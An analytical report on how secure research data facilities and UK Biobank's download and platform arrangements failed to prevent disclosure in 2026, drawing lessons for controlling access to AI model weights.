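# How Well Secure Research Data Facilities Have Prevented Disclosure, and What Their Record Shows About Protecting AI Model Weights

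## What secure research data facilities do and what counts as a failure

Statistics offices, health services and biobanks hold records about individual people, households and firms, which statisticians call microdata. A secure research facility lets outside researchers analyse microdata on computers that the data holder controls, without taking the records away. The term covers the research data centres of statistics offices and the trusted research environments common in British health research. Some of these facilities are large. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the United Kingdom's official statistics, has accredited more than 6,000 researchers. About 1,900 of them are working on some 800 projects at any one time, according to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, a page in the annual report of ADR UK, a partnership for research on government records.

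AI developers face a related problem with model weights, the numerical values a model learns from its training data. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model, and the sender cannot withdraw a copy once it is sent (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026, *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that only vetted researchers be allowed to download the weights of the riskiest models, and it cites biomedical data repositories as an example to follow.

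### Why researchers need individual records

Published tables answer the questions that the statistics office anticipated. A table of exam results by region and a table of wages by region cannot show whether pupils who did badly at school earn little as adults. A researcher needs each person's exam result and wage in the same record to find that out. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) gives other examples, such as studying the long-term effects of a drug or whether a rehabilitation charity's clients reoffend.

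Refusing access also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. In *Microdata Access and Privacy*, Ritchie (2021) gives the examples of a social programme that nobody could scrutinise and deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic that better information might have prevented. Ritchie has worked on data access since the early 2000s and favours more of it, but concedes the privacy advocates' main point that every extra user and every transfer adds another way for records to leak. Good management does not eliminate that added risk.

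Data holders normally de-identify records before any researcher sees them, by removing names, addresses and similar identifiers. The rest of each record stays because the research depends on it, but it can be enough to recognise someone. Desai and colleagues rank identifiers by how directly they point to a person. Names come first, then official numbers such as social security numbers, then indirect identifiers such as postcode, age and occupation. Last come records with no ordinary identifiers but one exceptional value, and they give the example of a 109-year-old man living in Brussels.

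Combinations of ordinary facts can identify a person nearly as well as a rare one, such as being 109 years old. *AgentDoxx* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that a handful of places and times, or a few card purchases, will single out one person in a large file. Somebody who knows those facts can find that person's row and read everything else on it. Two well-known cases are the film ratings that Netflix released for a competition and the search logs that AOL published. Such matching used to take expertise and a lot of manual work, which *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes as a practical bottleneck that AI agents now weaken. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that identified pseudonymous forum users and interview participants at high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.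 It named 9 of 33 scientists in one set of interviews, according to *AgentDoxx*.

Those experiments used free text, which contains far more clues than a row of coded survey answers, so they do not measure the risk to a typical census file. But they weaken any older judgement that a file was safe because nobody would make the effort to identify the people in it.

### Three arrangements for access

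In the loosest arrangement, the researcher downloads a copy of the data under a contract to protect it, use it only for the agreed purpose and delete it afterwards. Bailie and Gong (2025) observe in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* that the data holder then has no direct control over how users store or share the file. Data holders therefore usually make the data less identifying before releasing it. The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) reserves its "safeguarded" tier, which registered users can normally download, for files that it no longer classes as personal data but that may still carry some risk.

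Contracts can also include terms that are awkward to follow. Desai and colleagues recall a file that researchers could open only on a restricted server, on condition that they destroyed every copy at the end, including backups. So the researchers had to load the data each working day and remove it before the overnight backup.

Downloading is still the usual way to work with research data. *Defending the Data Access Spectrum* (Welpton, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) calls licensed files the workhorse of academic research and reports that the UK Data Service sees far more use of them than of its secure facility. Students and overseas researchers often cannot get access to a facility. The article responds to suggestions that all individual-level records should move into secure facilities, so it argues for downloads as well as describing their use.

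A remote platform without output checking gives the data holder more control than sending out copies, which may sit forgotten on a laptop. The records stay on the operator's servers, researchers log in from elsewhere, and the operator can record what they do and close their accounts. But researchers decide what to take out. Only the contract forbids them from exporting a file of half a million rows by the same route as a table of averages. *ReLEAF* (2026) criticises trusted research environments for relying too heavily on researchers' trustworthiness once they are inside, and this criticism applies most strongly to platforms that don't check outputs. UK Biobank, a health study, had already replaced downloads with a platform when its de-identified records appeared for sale online in April 2026 (Inoue and Viberg Johansson, *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, 2026).

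The strictest of the three kinds of facility checks results before releasing them. In the United States, the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* describes a network of research data centres whose microdata never leave a computer centre in Bowie, Maryland. Researchers work at thin clients, stripped-down machines that show a picture of the server's screen and send back keystrokes and mouse movements. Staff then review anything a researcher wants to take away, a step called output checking. An airlock is the technical gate that holds a file until it passes this review.

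An airlock can check files entering a facility as well as those leaving it. Our Future Health, a British health research programme, inspects every file that researchers want to move into or out of a restricted project and compares it with their description of it, according to its *Importing and Exporting Files Through the Airlock*. Incoming files matter because an outside list could restore the names the data holder removed. These controls take staff time and patience. *It does what it says on the tin* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, says a secure environment like this is difficult to work in because colleagues cannot easily look at the data together. HDR UK asks for automated checking where possible and a way to appeal against refusals in *SAFE Outputs*, its set of requirements for health facilities.

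### One project from application to published table

Suppose an economist wants to know whether pupils who change school at fourteen do worse in their exams at sixteen. The Department for Education holds the records, and she applies to use them through the ONS's Secure Research Service.

A researcher first needs accreditation. The ONS requires either a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. She must also take a course on data security and disclosure, pass its test and accept a declaration that binds her to confidentiality. Her name then appears on a public register, and the accreditation lasts five years.

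Her project needs its own approval. ONS staff check that it is feasible, a specialist centre assesses the ethics, the department that owns the data may have to consent, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits the project. In the year to September 2026, the median application took 50 working days, including time back with the applicant, and the ONS took a median of 17 more working days to make the data available. She then gets access to a project space that holds de-identified versions of the datasets she requested.

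The most restrictive dataset in her project determines where she can work. She may have to use a safe room at an ONS office or a SafePod, a small secure room of the same standard, usually at a university. For less sensitive data, she may be able to work in her own office or at her registered home address if her university has an agreement with the ONS. The ONS forbids her to log in from abroad or to use a phone for anything except login codes, and it continuously monitors her use of the system.

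Some months later, she has a table she wants to take out of the facility. ONS officers check every output that researchers ask to remove, whether a table, a passage of text or a full paper, against the project's aims and the confidentiality of the people in the data (ADR UK, *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*). For her data, the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) sets the normal minimum count at ten pupils, but she can argue for an exception if a smaller number is vital to the research. If she had trained a machine learning model, she could have taken out tables and charts of its results but not the model file, because the ONS bars the export of such files. Large models can retain details of individual training records, as Brännvall and colleagues note. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends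 a similar bar on exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous biological data.

Once the table passes, she publishes it, and no safeguard reaches it any more.

### The Five Safes

Most facilities of this kind now describe their safeguards with a framework called the Five Safes. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), it took shape at the ONS in 2002 with four headings. *Safe projects* covers whether the use of the data is appropriate, *safe people* whether the users will handle the data properly, *safe settings* how far the place and the computer system prevent misuse, and *safe outputs* whether the results could identify anyone. By 2008 the ONS had added *safe data*, which covers whether the data have the right level of detail. In the economist's case, the five headings correspond, in order, to the project approval, the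 training, the safe room, the output check and the removal of names.

"Safe" here is a matter of degree. The framework's central claim is that planners can consider each heading separately but must judge the arrangement as a whole, since a strong control under one heading can make up for a weak one under another. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with different versions of a single dataset. If the office puts the data on the open internet, they must be fully anonymous, because no other control protects them. A licensed download can keep more detail, because the office knows something about the users. A controlled facility can remove the names and leave the records otherwise almost intact, because vetting, training, isolation and output checking also protect them.

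By the same reasoning, the safeguards depend on each other. The computer system affects how often users make mistakes, and what users have learned affects how well the system works, so nobody can score the five headings separately and add up the results. If a facility justifies holding very detailed records by pointing to its output checking, it loses that justification when the checks are weak. A platform with no output checking must make up the missing protection through its users, its settings or less detailed data.

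Critics have called the framework a box-ticking exercise. Green and Ritchie agree that it can be one, and mention a government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless. They argue that the fault in such cases lies in the implementation. This is partly fair, but if every failure is blamed on implementation, no incident can count against the framework. The evidence therefore has to come from what particular facilities did and what went wrong in them.

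### Four events that people call a breach

The term "breach" is too broad for counting failures. The legal definition of a personal data breach, which the UK Data Service reproduces in its policy, includes accidental loss and destruction. A technician who accidentally wipes a disc may therefore cause a breach without revealing any information about anyone.

A *rule violation* is any departure from the conditions of access. The UK Data Service's examples include logging in from an unsuitable place and taking a prohibited item into a secure room. A *disclosure incident* occurs when confidential information reaches someone who is not authorised to have it, such as when a researcher passes records to a colleague outside the project. *Re-identification* means linking a de-identified record to the person it describes. Researchers re-identified people in the Netflix ratings data to show how poorly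 it had been anonymised. *Harm* is what the person suffers as a result, and *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) gives the example of an insurer that uses re-linked health records to refuse medical cover.

Any of the first three can occur without the others, as some invented events from the economist's project show.

| Event | Rule violation | Disclosure incident | Re-identification | Harm |
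|---|---|---|---|---|
| She answers a text message at the terminal | Yes | No | No | No |
| She gives de-identified records to a friend, who never tries to identify anyone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Staff approve a table in good faith, and a reader works out one pupil's result from it | No | Yes | No, the reader never sees a record | Not necessarily |
| She recognises a cousin in the data and tells nobody | No | Arguable | Yes | No |
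| A leaked file reaches an employer, who finds a job applicant in it and rejects her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approved table is a case of statistical disclosure, in which published or released results reveal something confidential. Recognising the cousin is harder to classify, because the economist had permission to see the row but not to know whose it was. Green and Ritchie list such spontaneous recognition among the events that mathematical models of disclosure risk cannot represent. Under UK Data Service rules, a deliberate search for the cousin would be penalised even if it failed, with permanent suspension for the researcher and a year's suspension for the whole institution.

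Official categories draw further distinctions. If the economist takes statistical results out of the UK Data Service's secure facility without permission, she breaks a procedure, and she may also commit a crime if the results contain personal data. Passing a safeguarded download to an unregistered colleague violates the licence, but it is not necessarily a personal data breach, because the service does not normally class safeguarded files as personal data. Two organisations could therefore record identical events but report different numbers of breaches.

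Newspapers may also report a breach when no records have been released. In the 2000s, British newspapers reported that a large supermarket was using census microdata to send mail to individuals, but the supermarket had used published census tables to target promotions by area, as Ritchie recounts. No record had left the census office, but the census team still had to spend time rebutting the reports.

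## Leaks from copies held on researchers' own machines

For twelve years, UK Biobank relied on contracts to protect the data that researchers downloaded. It recruited 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010, questioned and measured them, took biological samples, and has since followed their health through hospital and other records. From 2012 it sent de-identified copies of the data to approved researchers, whose institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, normally for three years, with the usual duties to protect the data and delete them at the end. By mid-2024, when the downloads largely stopped, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies. That figure comes from an Oversight Committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June, after sellers had advertised participants' records on a Chinese marketplace.

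UK Biobank had safeguards besides the contract, and the committee sorts them under the Five Safes. Staff vetted researchers, approved projects and removed names. Under "safe settings", though, the committee lists only the agreement and its security requirements, so this safeguard relied on researchers keeping to the agreement. Under "safe outputs" it lists UK Biobank's review of publications. Staff compared each paper with the approved project and checked its authors against the list of registered researchers. Neither check would have caught a data file that a researcher had posted online with the paper's code, which is how most of the careless exposures that the committee describes happened.

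### How participant records reach a public code site

Scientific journals often require authors to publish the code behind their results so others can check the work. Authors usually put it on GitHub, by far the largest public site for code. The following case is invented but typical.

1. A researcher downloads a participant file and saves it in the same folder as her analysis scripts, where the scripts can find it.
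2. She works in a notebook, a kind of file that stores code together with whatever the code printed. She prints the first ten rows to check that the data loaded properly, and those ten people's records are now part of the notebook.
3. She keeps the folder under Git, a program that records every version of every file. Unless she tells it to ignore the data file, Git records that too.
4. A journal accepts her paper and asks for the code. She uploads the whole folder to GitHub, and the notebook and the data file go with it.
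5. She spots the data file a week later and deletes it. The old version remains in the project's history, where any visitor can open it.

She meant no harm and had broken no rule before she uploaded the folder. Anyone may have copied it after that. Archives such as Software Heritage also keep copies of public code, so deleting the data from GitHub does not necessarily remove it from the internet.

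The Oversight Committee proposes keeping the records on UK Biobank's own platform, so that researchers have no downloaded data files to post. That would be a large gain, but the committee is too optimistic when it writes that "then the issue resolves itself". According to UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, scripts written for the platform may also carry participant data into a code repository. A researcher can print the ten rows in the notebook as easily on a remote server as on a laptop, so someone still has to check the notebook before it leaves the platform.

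### The UK Biobank exposures

UK Biobank first found participant data on a code site in 2022. The researcher removed the data, and UK Biobank reminded all approved researchers of their legal duty not to share it. It then found more cases as more journals asked for code, according to *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, a letter to participants from the study's chief executive (Collins, 2026).

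Collins was replying to the Guardian, which reported on 14 March 2026 that de-identified records had appeared online dozens of times. One dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. UK Biobank confirmed that researchers had sometimes published participants' data by accident, the trade publication Digital Health reported three days later in *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

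In the letter, Collins told participants that "a small proportion" of researchers had made this mistake and that there had been no "hack or data breach". Although nobody had hacked UK Biobank, health records had reached people with no authority to see them, so each posting was a disclosure incident whether or not the records carried names. By June the chair of the Oversight Committee had apologised because UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data, though the apology came only in response to the marketplace listings.

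The phrase "small proportion" is probably accurate. UK Biobank had approved more than 20,000 researchers, and the legal notices described below named 170 developers, under 1% as many. The comparison is rough, because some of those developers may never have been approved researchers, and most approved researchers may never have published any code. But the share of researchers who are careless matters much less to a participant than the size of the file that one of them posts. The largest dataset in the Guardian's report covered about four-fifths of everyone who ever joined the study.

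### What the takedown notices count

Most of the public evidence on the number of exposures comes from copyright notices. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a rights holder can send a website a notice demanding that it remove infringing material, and GitHub publishes the notices it receives. Luc Rocher, who studies privacy at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted them and posted the results on a technology forum as Cynddl, in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*. Rocher reported 110 notices from UK Biobank in April 2026, aimed at 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers around the world.

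A month earlier, the Guardian had reported at least 80 notices. Because that was a minimum, UK Biobank may not have sent 30 more in the weeks between. In June, Rocher said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the data had "been leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year". Rocher did not say whether this meant files, repositories, separate postings or something else, so the figure cannot simply replace the April count.

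A notice shows that UK Biobank objected to something in a repository, but not what the file contained, how many people it covered, whether anyone downloaded it or whether the person who posted it ever had permission to use the data. One notice might concern hospital histories for 400,000 people, and another only a column of participant numbers. Some of the 197 repositories may be copies of others, since GitHub users can duplicate a public project with one click. Some notices may also be false alarms. UK Biobank tells researchers who publish synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) to avoid seven-digit participant numbers, presumably because its scanners would flag them as real.

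The count also misses exposures. UK Biobank asks researchers to take the data down voluntarily and uses legal notices for the rest, so a researcher who deletes the file when asked leaves no public trace. *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), from the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, says UK Biobank admits that it sends a notice only after failing to identify and contact the researcher. It argues that either UK Biobank did not know who held the account or the researcher did not care enough to reply. On that account, the contract had already failed twice before each of the 110 notices, once when the data went online and again when UK Biobank tried to reach the person bound to remove them.

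UK Biobank's later rules lend this some support. It began requiring researchers to register the usernames of their public code accounts only on 30 April 2026. Researchers also had to search their old repositories by that date, and must now run a checking tool on new files before posting them. A training module on code sites became compulsory a month earlier, four years after the first known exposure.

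UK Biobank now relies on daily automated searches of GitHub and several similar sites to find uploaded participant data. A fast scan checks each file's full history for patterns such as participant numbers. AI agents then read the repository to work out what the project does and whether it exposes real data, and a manual check follows. UK Biobank says it identifies cases within 24 hours, which may well be true for public repositories on the sites it searches. Such scans cannot reach files in private repositories or shared cloud folders.

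In its guidance on code repositories, UK Biobank asks researchers to report accidental sharing at once and warns that they may lose their access if they don't. But in a message to researchers in summer 2026, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, described posting participant data with code as a material breach of the agreement, for which "sanctions will be applied". A researcher who finds participant data in an old shared notebook that nobody else has noticed must therefore admit to a punishable breach to comply with the guidance. More researchers would presumably report themselves if doing so reduced the penalty, but neither document contains a promise of leniency.

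### Whether the leaked records identify anyone

UK Biobank's main defence is that the leaked records carry no names. The Guardian tested this defence with a volunteer's consent. She told a reporter her month and year of birth and details of one major operation, and the reporter used them to identify her hospital diagnoses in a leaked dataset.

A month of birth and one operation can be enough to identify a person's record. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so their birth dates span about 30 years, or 360 months. If 400,000 people were spread evenly over those months, about 1,100 would share each one. If one person in a thousand had had a particular operation, it would appear in about one of those 1,100 records. A common procedure such as cataract surgery would appear in many more, and the reporter would have needed another fact, such as the date.

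Collins does not consider the test a failure of confidentiality, because the participant supplied the information herself. The letter says that in 14 years there has been "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". It acknowledges that someone could identify a participant if they had specific matching information from another source and knew it belonged to that participant.

Many people know facts like these about someone else. A former spouse, colleague or employer may easily know when a person was born and that she had a kidney removed. The volunteer's consent made the test ethical, but the search would have returned the same record to someone who had learned those facts at work. medConfidential makes this objection and adds that anyone who knows of one event can find the rest of that person's records, because every row about her carries the same participant number.

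Several obstacles make it harder to identify people in leaked files. UK Biobank gives participants different numbers in different projects, so nobody can link files from two projects by number alone. It also withholds exact dates of birth, free-text medical notes and rare occupations. Someone looking for a particular person often does not know whether that person took part. Only a small fraction of British adults did, so a single matching record might belong to a stranger with the same birth month and the same operation. The Guardian's test was easier than a search without that knowledge, because its volunteer was known to have taken part.

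Rocher and Morley answer the point about strangers in their BMJ article, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. They cite earlier work, co-written by Rocher, showing that individual records are often unique and open to re-identification even when a dataset covers only part of the population. The more facts someone has about a person, the less likely it is that a stranger shares them all, and a hospital history with dates contains many. Rocher and Morley also object to UK Biobank's reliance on the word "de-identified". The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, treats data as personal if someone could re-identify the people in it using public resources and ordinary investigative methods, so removing names does not settle how much protection the law requires.

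UK Biobank's own documents are inconsistent about whether the released data could identify participants. The Oversight Committee's chair tells participants that the data contain no "indirectly identifiable information", such as rare occupations or free-text notes. But an annex to the same report says that researchers can request a participant's location to within a one-kilometre square, and that genetic sequences are inherently unique to a person. The annex adds that identifying someone from a sequence would require a second sequence from a source that names them. Elsewhere, the committee accepts that a motivated person could identify a participant by combining the data with public information, "but not easily".

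The committee also uses the absence of known cases to put the rate of re-identification at fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years. That figure could count only cases UK Biobank heard about, and someone who quietly looked up a neighbour would have no reason to report it. The committee is more careful in its recommendations, where it finds "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification and proposes an outside study that would take account of the newest AI models, participants' social media habits and rare conditions.

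The Guardian's test is strong evidence that a person can be found in the leaked data. One successful match does not show how many of the 400,000 people could be found as easily, or by whom, and nobody has published that calculation for the leaked file.

### Copies that nobody has confirmed deleting

The files exposed on code sites came from a much larger collection held on university servers, laptops and backup drives. The Oversight Committee counts these holdings sometimes by project and sometimes by institution. The figures are easy to misread because a project can involve several institutions, each with its own agreement, and an institution can run many projects.

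| When | Unit | Number | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to mid-2024 | Projects | More than 4,000 | Had received downloaded data |
| Mid-2024 | Projects | About 3,000 | Still running and holding copies |
| April 2026 | Projects | About 1,200 | Still running with copies, all due to end by April 2027 |
| June 2026 | Institutions | About 1,500 | Once had permission to download |
| June 2026 | Institutions | About 700 | Agreement expired, deletion not confirmed |
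| June 2026 | Institutions | About 200 | Had exemptions from the 2024 restriction on downloads |

*Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, by the campaign group medConfidential, concludes that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm deletion. It divides the 700 institutions that had not confirmed by a total of 1,500. The division is right if the 700 are all among the 1,500, as they presumably are. But some of the 1,500 had projects still running in 2026 and so had nothing to confirm yet. Among the institutions whose deadline had passed, the share that failed to confirm may well have been above half.

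UK Biobank asked project leads to delete their data and then confirm that they had done so. A lead who did not confirm may have wiped the drive in 2019, changed jobs and never seen the reminder. Others may have confirmed in good faith without knowing about a copy on a former student's laptop. We therefore cannot tell from either the 700 or the remaining institutions how many copies survive.

The contract did give UK Biobank stronger powers. It allows UK Biobank to audit deletion and requires institutions to certify their compliance every year or have their access suspended. The committee calls these forms "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, although institutions submit them only once a year. About 700 institutions had still not confirmed deletion when the committee reported. The committee recommended that UK Biobank begin "risk-based" audits, which suggests that UK Biobank had made little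 use of its audit power before.

The exemptions are a different problem, because these institutions have permission to hold their copies, typically until the end of 2026. Medical imaging researchers had objected in 2024 that the platform lacked the tools they needed. Louise Thomas, a professor of metabolic imaging, told the Science Media Centre that models in her field can take months to develop and run, even on specialised processors, and that this work is not feasible on the platform. Without the exemption, she said, "this work will stop". Thomas declared her interest as an imaging researcher, but the objection is still serious, because a rule that every copy must be deleted would end some legitimate research unless the platform improves first.

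### Recovering copies and auditing recipients

UK Biobank began seriously pursuing the old copies after the marketplace listings. On 28 April 2026 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that UK Biobank was contacting all the institutions again to confirm deletion. He was answering Lord Tarassenko, a UK Biobank participant, who wanted it to work with privacy researchers and look more actively for rule-breaking (Hansard, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). In the summer Collins told researchers that only those who had met their obligations, including deleting data from finished projects, would regain access to the platform.

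That threat should work on a university with current projects, but it gives no leverage over one whose researchers finished in 2018 and don't plan to return. Forgotten copies also seem most likely at universities of the second kind.

UK Biobank then announced in August that it would hire KPMG, an accountancy firm, and BSI, a standards and certification company, to collect evidence of deletion for projects at about 1,000 institutions. It skipped competitive tendering on grounds of "extreme and unavoidable urgency", according to UK Biobank's *Data deletion Inspections* (2026), and published the award notice on 1 September. The notice does not explain how the 1,000 institutions relate to the earlier 700. The larger figure may include institutions whose projects were still running, since the notice covers both completed and ongoing work.

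The firms can ask for server logs, wiping certificates and signed statements. These will probably turn up copies that people had forgotten, but they cannot prove that no copy exists. A log that shows somebody deleted a file from one server will not show that a colleague had copied it to a memory stick the year before. Rocher adds that auditing downloads comes too late for any data already online, and thinks it is better to invest in systems such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data and never receive the records.

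NHS England supplies hospital records to UK Biobank and audits the organisations it supplies. In a remote audit in 2025, it rated the risk at UK Biobank as low, the lowest rating on its scale, but listed findings for UK Biobank to correct. By then UK Biobank had known for three years that its researchers sometimes posted participant data online.

The low rating and the exposures are compatible because the auditors were assessing how far UK Biobank had departed from its own agreement with NHS England. UK Biobank had shared the hospital records with thousands of research projects under a different contract. A good audit result for the first recipient of data provides little evidence of how well the next recipient protects its copy.

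UK Biobank's record doesn't give a failure rate for downloads in general. Its files hold detailed health histories, whereas most users of the UK Data Service download files that the service no longer classes as personal data. The researchers who use UK Biobank work in about 60 countries, and many of them publish code. A data holder with less detailed files and fewer users might have far fewer leaks, or it might have as many and not know because it has never searched GitHub for them.

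## Data taken out of a secure platform: UK Biobank in 2026

In April 2026, three sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace in China, advertised health records of UK Biobank participants. UK Biobank believes the records came from the platform it had built so that researchers would not need their own copies of the data. Careless researchers had already exposed records from such copies.

The fullest account is the report that UK Biobank's Oversight Committee published in June. Three trustees and two outside members of UK Biobank's information governance committee wrote it, with advice from an independent risk expert. Their secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the executives they interviewed. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) calls the report neither comprehensive nor forensic. That criticism seems harsh for the description of the platform, which is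 detailed and often unflattering. It is fairer for the account of the sellers, where the committee had to rely on what the hospitals involved told it.

### What the platform blocked and what it let through

UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform to all researchers in September 2021. Wellcome, a medical research charity, had given £20 million for it, mainly because the genome sequences of 500,000 people are too large to download. Sequences had to stay on the platform, but for almost three years researchers could still download hospital diagnoses and questionnaire answers.

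In July 2024 UK Biobank told researchers that new projects would have to work on the platform. By the end of August its engineers had marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable in new project workspaces and thousands of existing ones. Researchers could no longer save supplied files, such as the file of hospital diagnoses, to their own computers.

The marking applied to the file, though, and not to the information inside it. Researchers open the supplied files, calculate something and save the answer in a new file. The platform let them export these new files because journals require results. A new file could contain a table of average blood pressure by age or a table with one row for every participant, and no person or program checked which it contained.

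UK Biobank relied on researchers' promise not to alter participant data and pass it off as results, and a compulsory training course reminded them of this rule. UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings broke it by modifying the data and then exporting it. For anyone willing to break the rule, participant data on the platform had little more protection than data on a university server, although UK Biobank could at least keep logs and close accounts.

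Some of UK Biobank's defenders suggested that cost was a further barrier, since downloading everything would cost £1.5 million. medConfidential replies that this figure covers every raw sequence and image. It estimates that downloading just the health records, questionnaires and genetic summaries would cost about as much as a pint of beer.

UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked output checking. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that records from family doctors would not go on the platform until this was added. All three therefore considered the platform too weak for those records, but it still held hospital diagnoses, mental health questionnaires and blood measurements for half a million people. In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment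 "seemingly without output checking" and that nobody independent had assessed the claim.

### The listings on Xianyu

UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the study, from about 100 sellers. Nearly all offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download free from journals and public websites. Three appeared to offer records about individuals. UK Biobank identifies participants by different numbers in each project, so a screenshot showing a column of those numbers was enough to trace the data to a project.

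The listing that started the investigation offered tables covering all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer and traced the seller's screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher then reported that a postgraduate student who was not registered on the project had admitted to logging in as a registered colleague, exporting the data and offering it for sale. The project had also downloaded data in earlier years, so the hospital held a copy outside the platform. The committee's main evidence that the records on sale came from the platform and not from this older copy is the student's admission, as the lead researcher relayed it. The lead researcher has since confirmed deleting the project's data, but when the committee reported, UK Biobank had not yet obtained the same confirmation for the whole hospital.

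Another seller offered code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participant numbers. UK Biobank traced the numbers to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing approached the seller, examined the dataset on offer and said it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed and found that the dataset had gone to a different project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, which was working with three other institutions. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's numbers came to appear in an advertisement for the Shanghai project's data. UK Biobank banned both hospitals in the Beijing project but may reconsider when its investigation ends.

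The third advertisement was too vague to trace, so UK Biobank asked a contractor to obtain a sample. The sample contained a limited set of health outcomes and came from a project at Tongji Hospital. According to the project's lead researcher, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account to export the data and then advertised it. The hospital inspected the employee's storage devices and reported finding no other UK Biobank data.

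On 25 April, another anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that sells data analysis and training, of using participant records without permission. UK Biobank could not link the informant's sample to any project, but it found a screenshot in the company's training materials that came from a project at Soochow University, and it demanded an explanation.

The committee warns that UK Biobank "cannot independently verify" what the institutions told it, that nobody knows the sellers' motives, and that its understanding may change. The hospitals' explanations may be true, but a hospital facing a ban has a reason to blame a student or a temporary worker who never signed anything with UK Biobank. UK Biobank could check these explanations against the platform's logs, which might show which user exported what, and when. It had only begun to review the logs when the committee reported,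 and they may be incomplete.

It is similarly uncertain whether anyone bought the records. Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, wrote in his first letter to participants about the listings that "we were advised that no sales had been made". But Xianyu carries advertisements, and sellers deliver the goods by other means. Some of these sellers mentioned an online storage service. Alibaba may well be right that no sale went through its marketplace, but a private deal need not have left any trace there. UK Biobank's contractor did obtain real records from at least one seller. Removing the advertisement stopped new buyers from finding the seller but did not delete the seller's file.

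### Borrowed accounts

UK Biobank checks each researcher's background, screens them against sanctions lists and trains them, but its platform identifies only the account, not the person using it. In the Xiangya and Tongji cases, if the hospitals are right, someone UK Biobank had not vetted used a vetted researcher's account. The imaging researcher Louise Thomas told the Science Media Centre she was "very shocked" and asked whether anyone still casually shares login details.

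Login sharing may be less rare than that suggests. In many research groups a senior person holds the permission and a junior one runs the analysis, so lending a login saves the trouble of registering someone new. UK Biobank added multi-factor authentication, which normally requires something like a code from the user's phone as well as a password. This protects well against stolen passwords, but poorly against an account holder who reads the code aloud to a colleague. The committee does not give the date of this change or of the exports, or establish whether the account holders knew what was happening.

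Institutions must also confirm once a year that everyone with access is properly registered. This check would not reveal that someone had used another person's login unless somebody admitted it.

Output checking would probably have stopped the student from exporting half a million rows, regardless of whose account was used, but it would not have stopped the student from reading them. Disclosure occurred before any export, when the student opened the file and health records reached an unauthorised person. A supervised safe room makes it harder to borrow an account because staff can see who sits down, but UK Biobank serves researchers in about 60 countries and could hardly require them all to travel to one.

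The remaining deterrent is punishment. UK Biobank banned the hospitals, and the Information Commissioner's Office opened a separate enquiry into whether a third party had committed a criminal offence. Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue that technical safeguards such as audit logs need to be tied to holding institutions accountable for what later happens to the data. A hospital that risks losing access for all its researchers has a reason to care who uses its accounts, though the ban also affects colleagues who did nothing wrong.

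The committee concludes that external hacking played no part in this, although some newspapers called it hacking and UK Biobank asked them to correct the word. *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*, an April commentary by the health policy think tank PHG Foundation, reaches the same conclusion. It also says there was no malicious intent, which is hard to square with the committee's later account of people exporting records and advertising them. The committee notes that outsiders have hacked a number of healthcare organisations, but it names no secure research facility among them. Because the UK Biobank case involved no confirmed break-in from outside, it does not test how well such a facility would resist one.

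### Nine days from the tip to the closure

| April 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 | An anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emails UK Biobank about the first listing. Staff open an incident within an hour. |
| 15 | The general counsel tells the chief executive in the afternoon. |
| 17 | UK Biobank has now written to three institutions and notifies the Information Commissioner's Office. |
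| 20 | It asks the government to help persuade Alibaba to remove the listings. |
| 21 | The full board learns of the incident. |
| 23 | A minister makes a statement to the House of Commons, and UK Biobank closes the platform. |
| 28 | UK Biobank begins emailing participants individually. |

The committee criticises UK Biobank for telling its board too late and taking too long to contact participants. Participants who first heard the news from the media were the most upset. The committee is less critical of UK Biobank for keeping the platform open for nine days after the tip, and for six days after tracing data to particular projects. During that time, any other researcher could have exported participant records in the same way. UK Biobank suspended access at the government's request.

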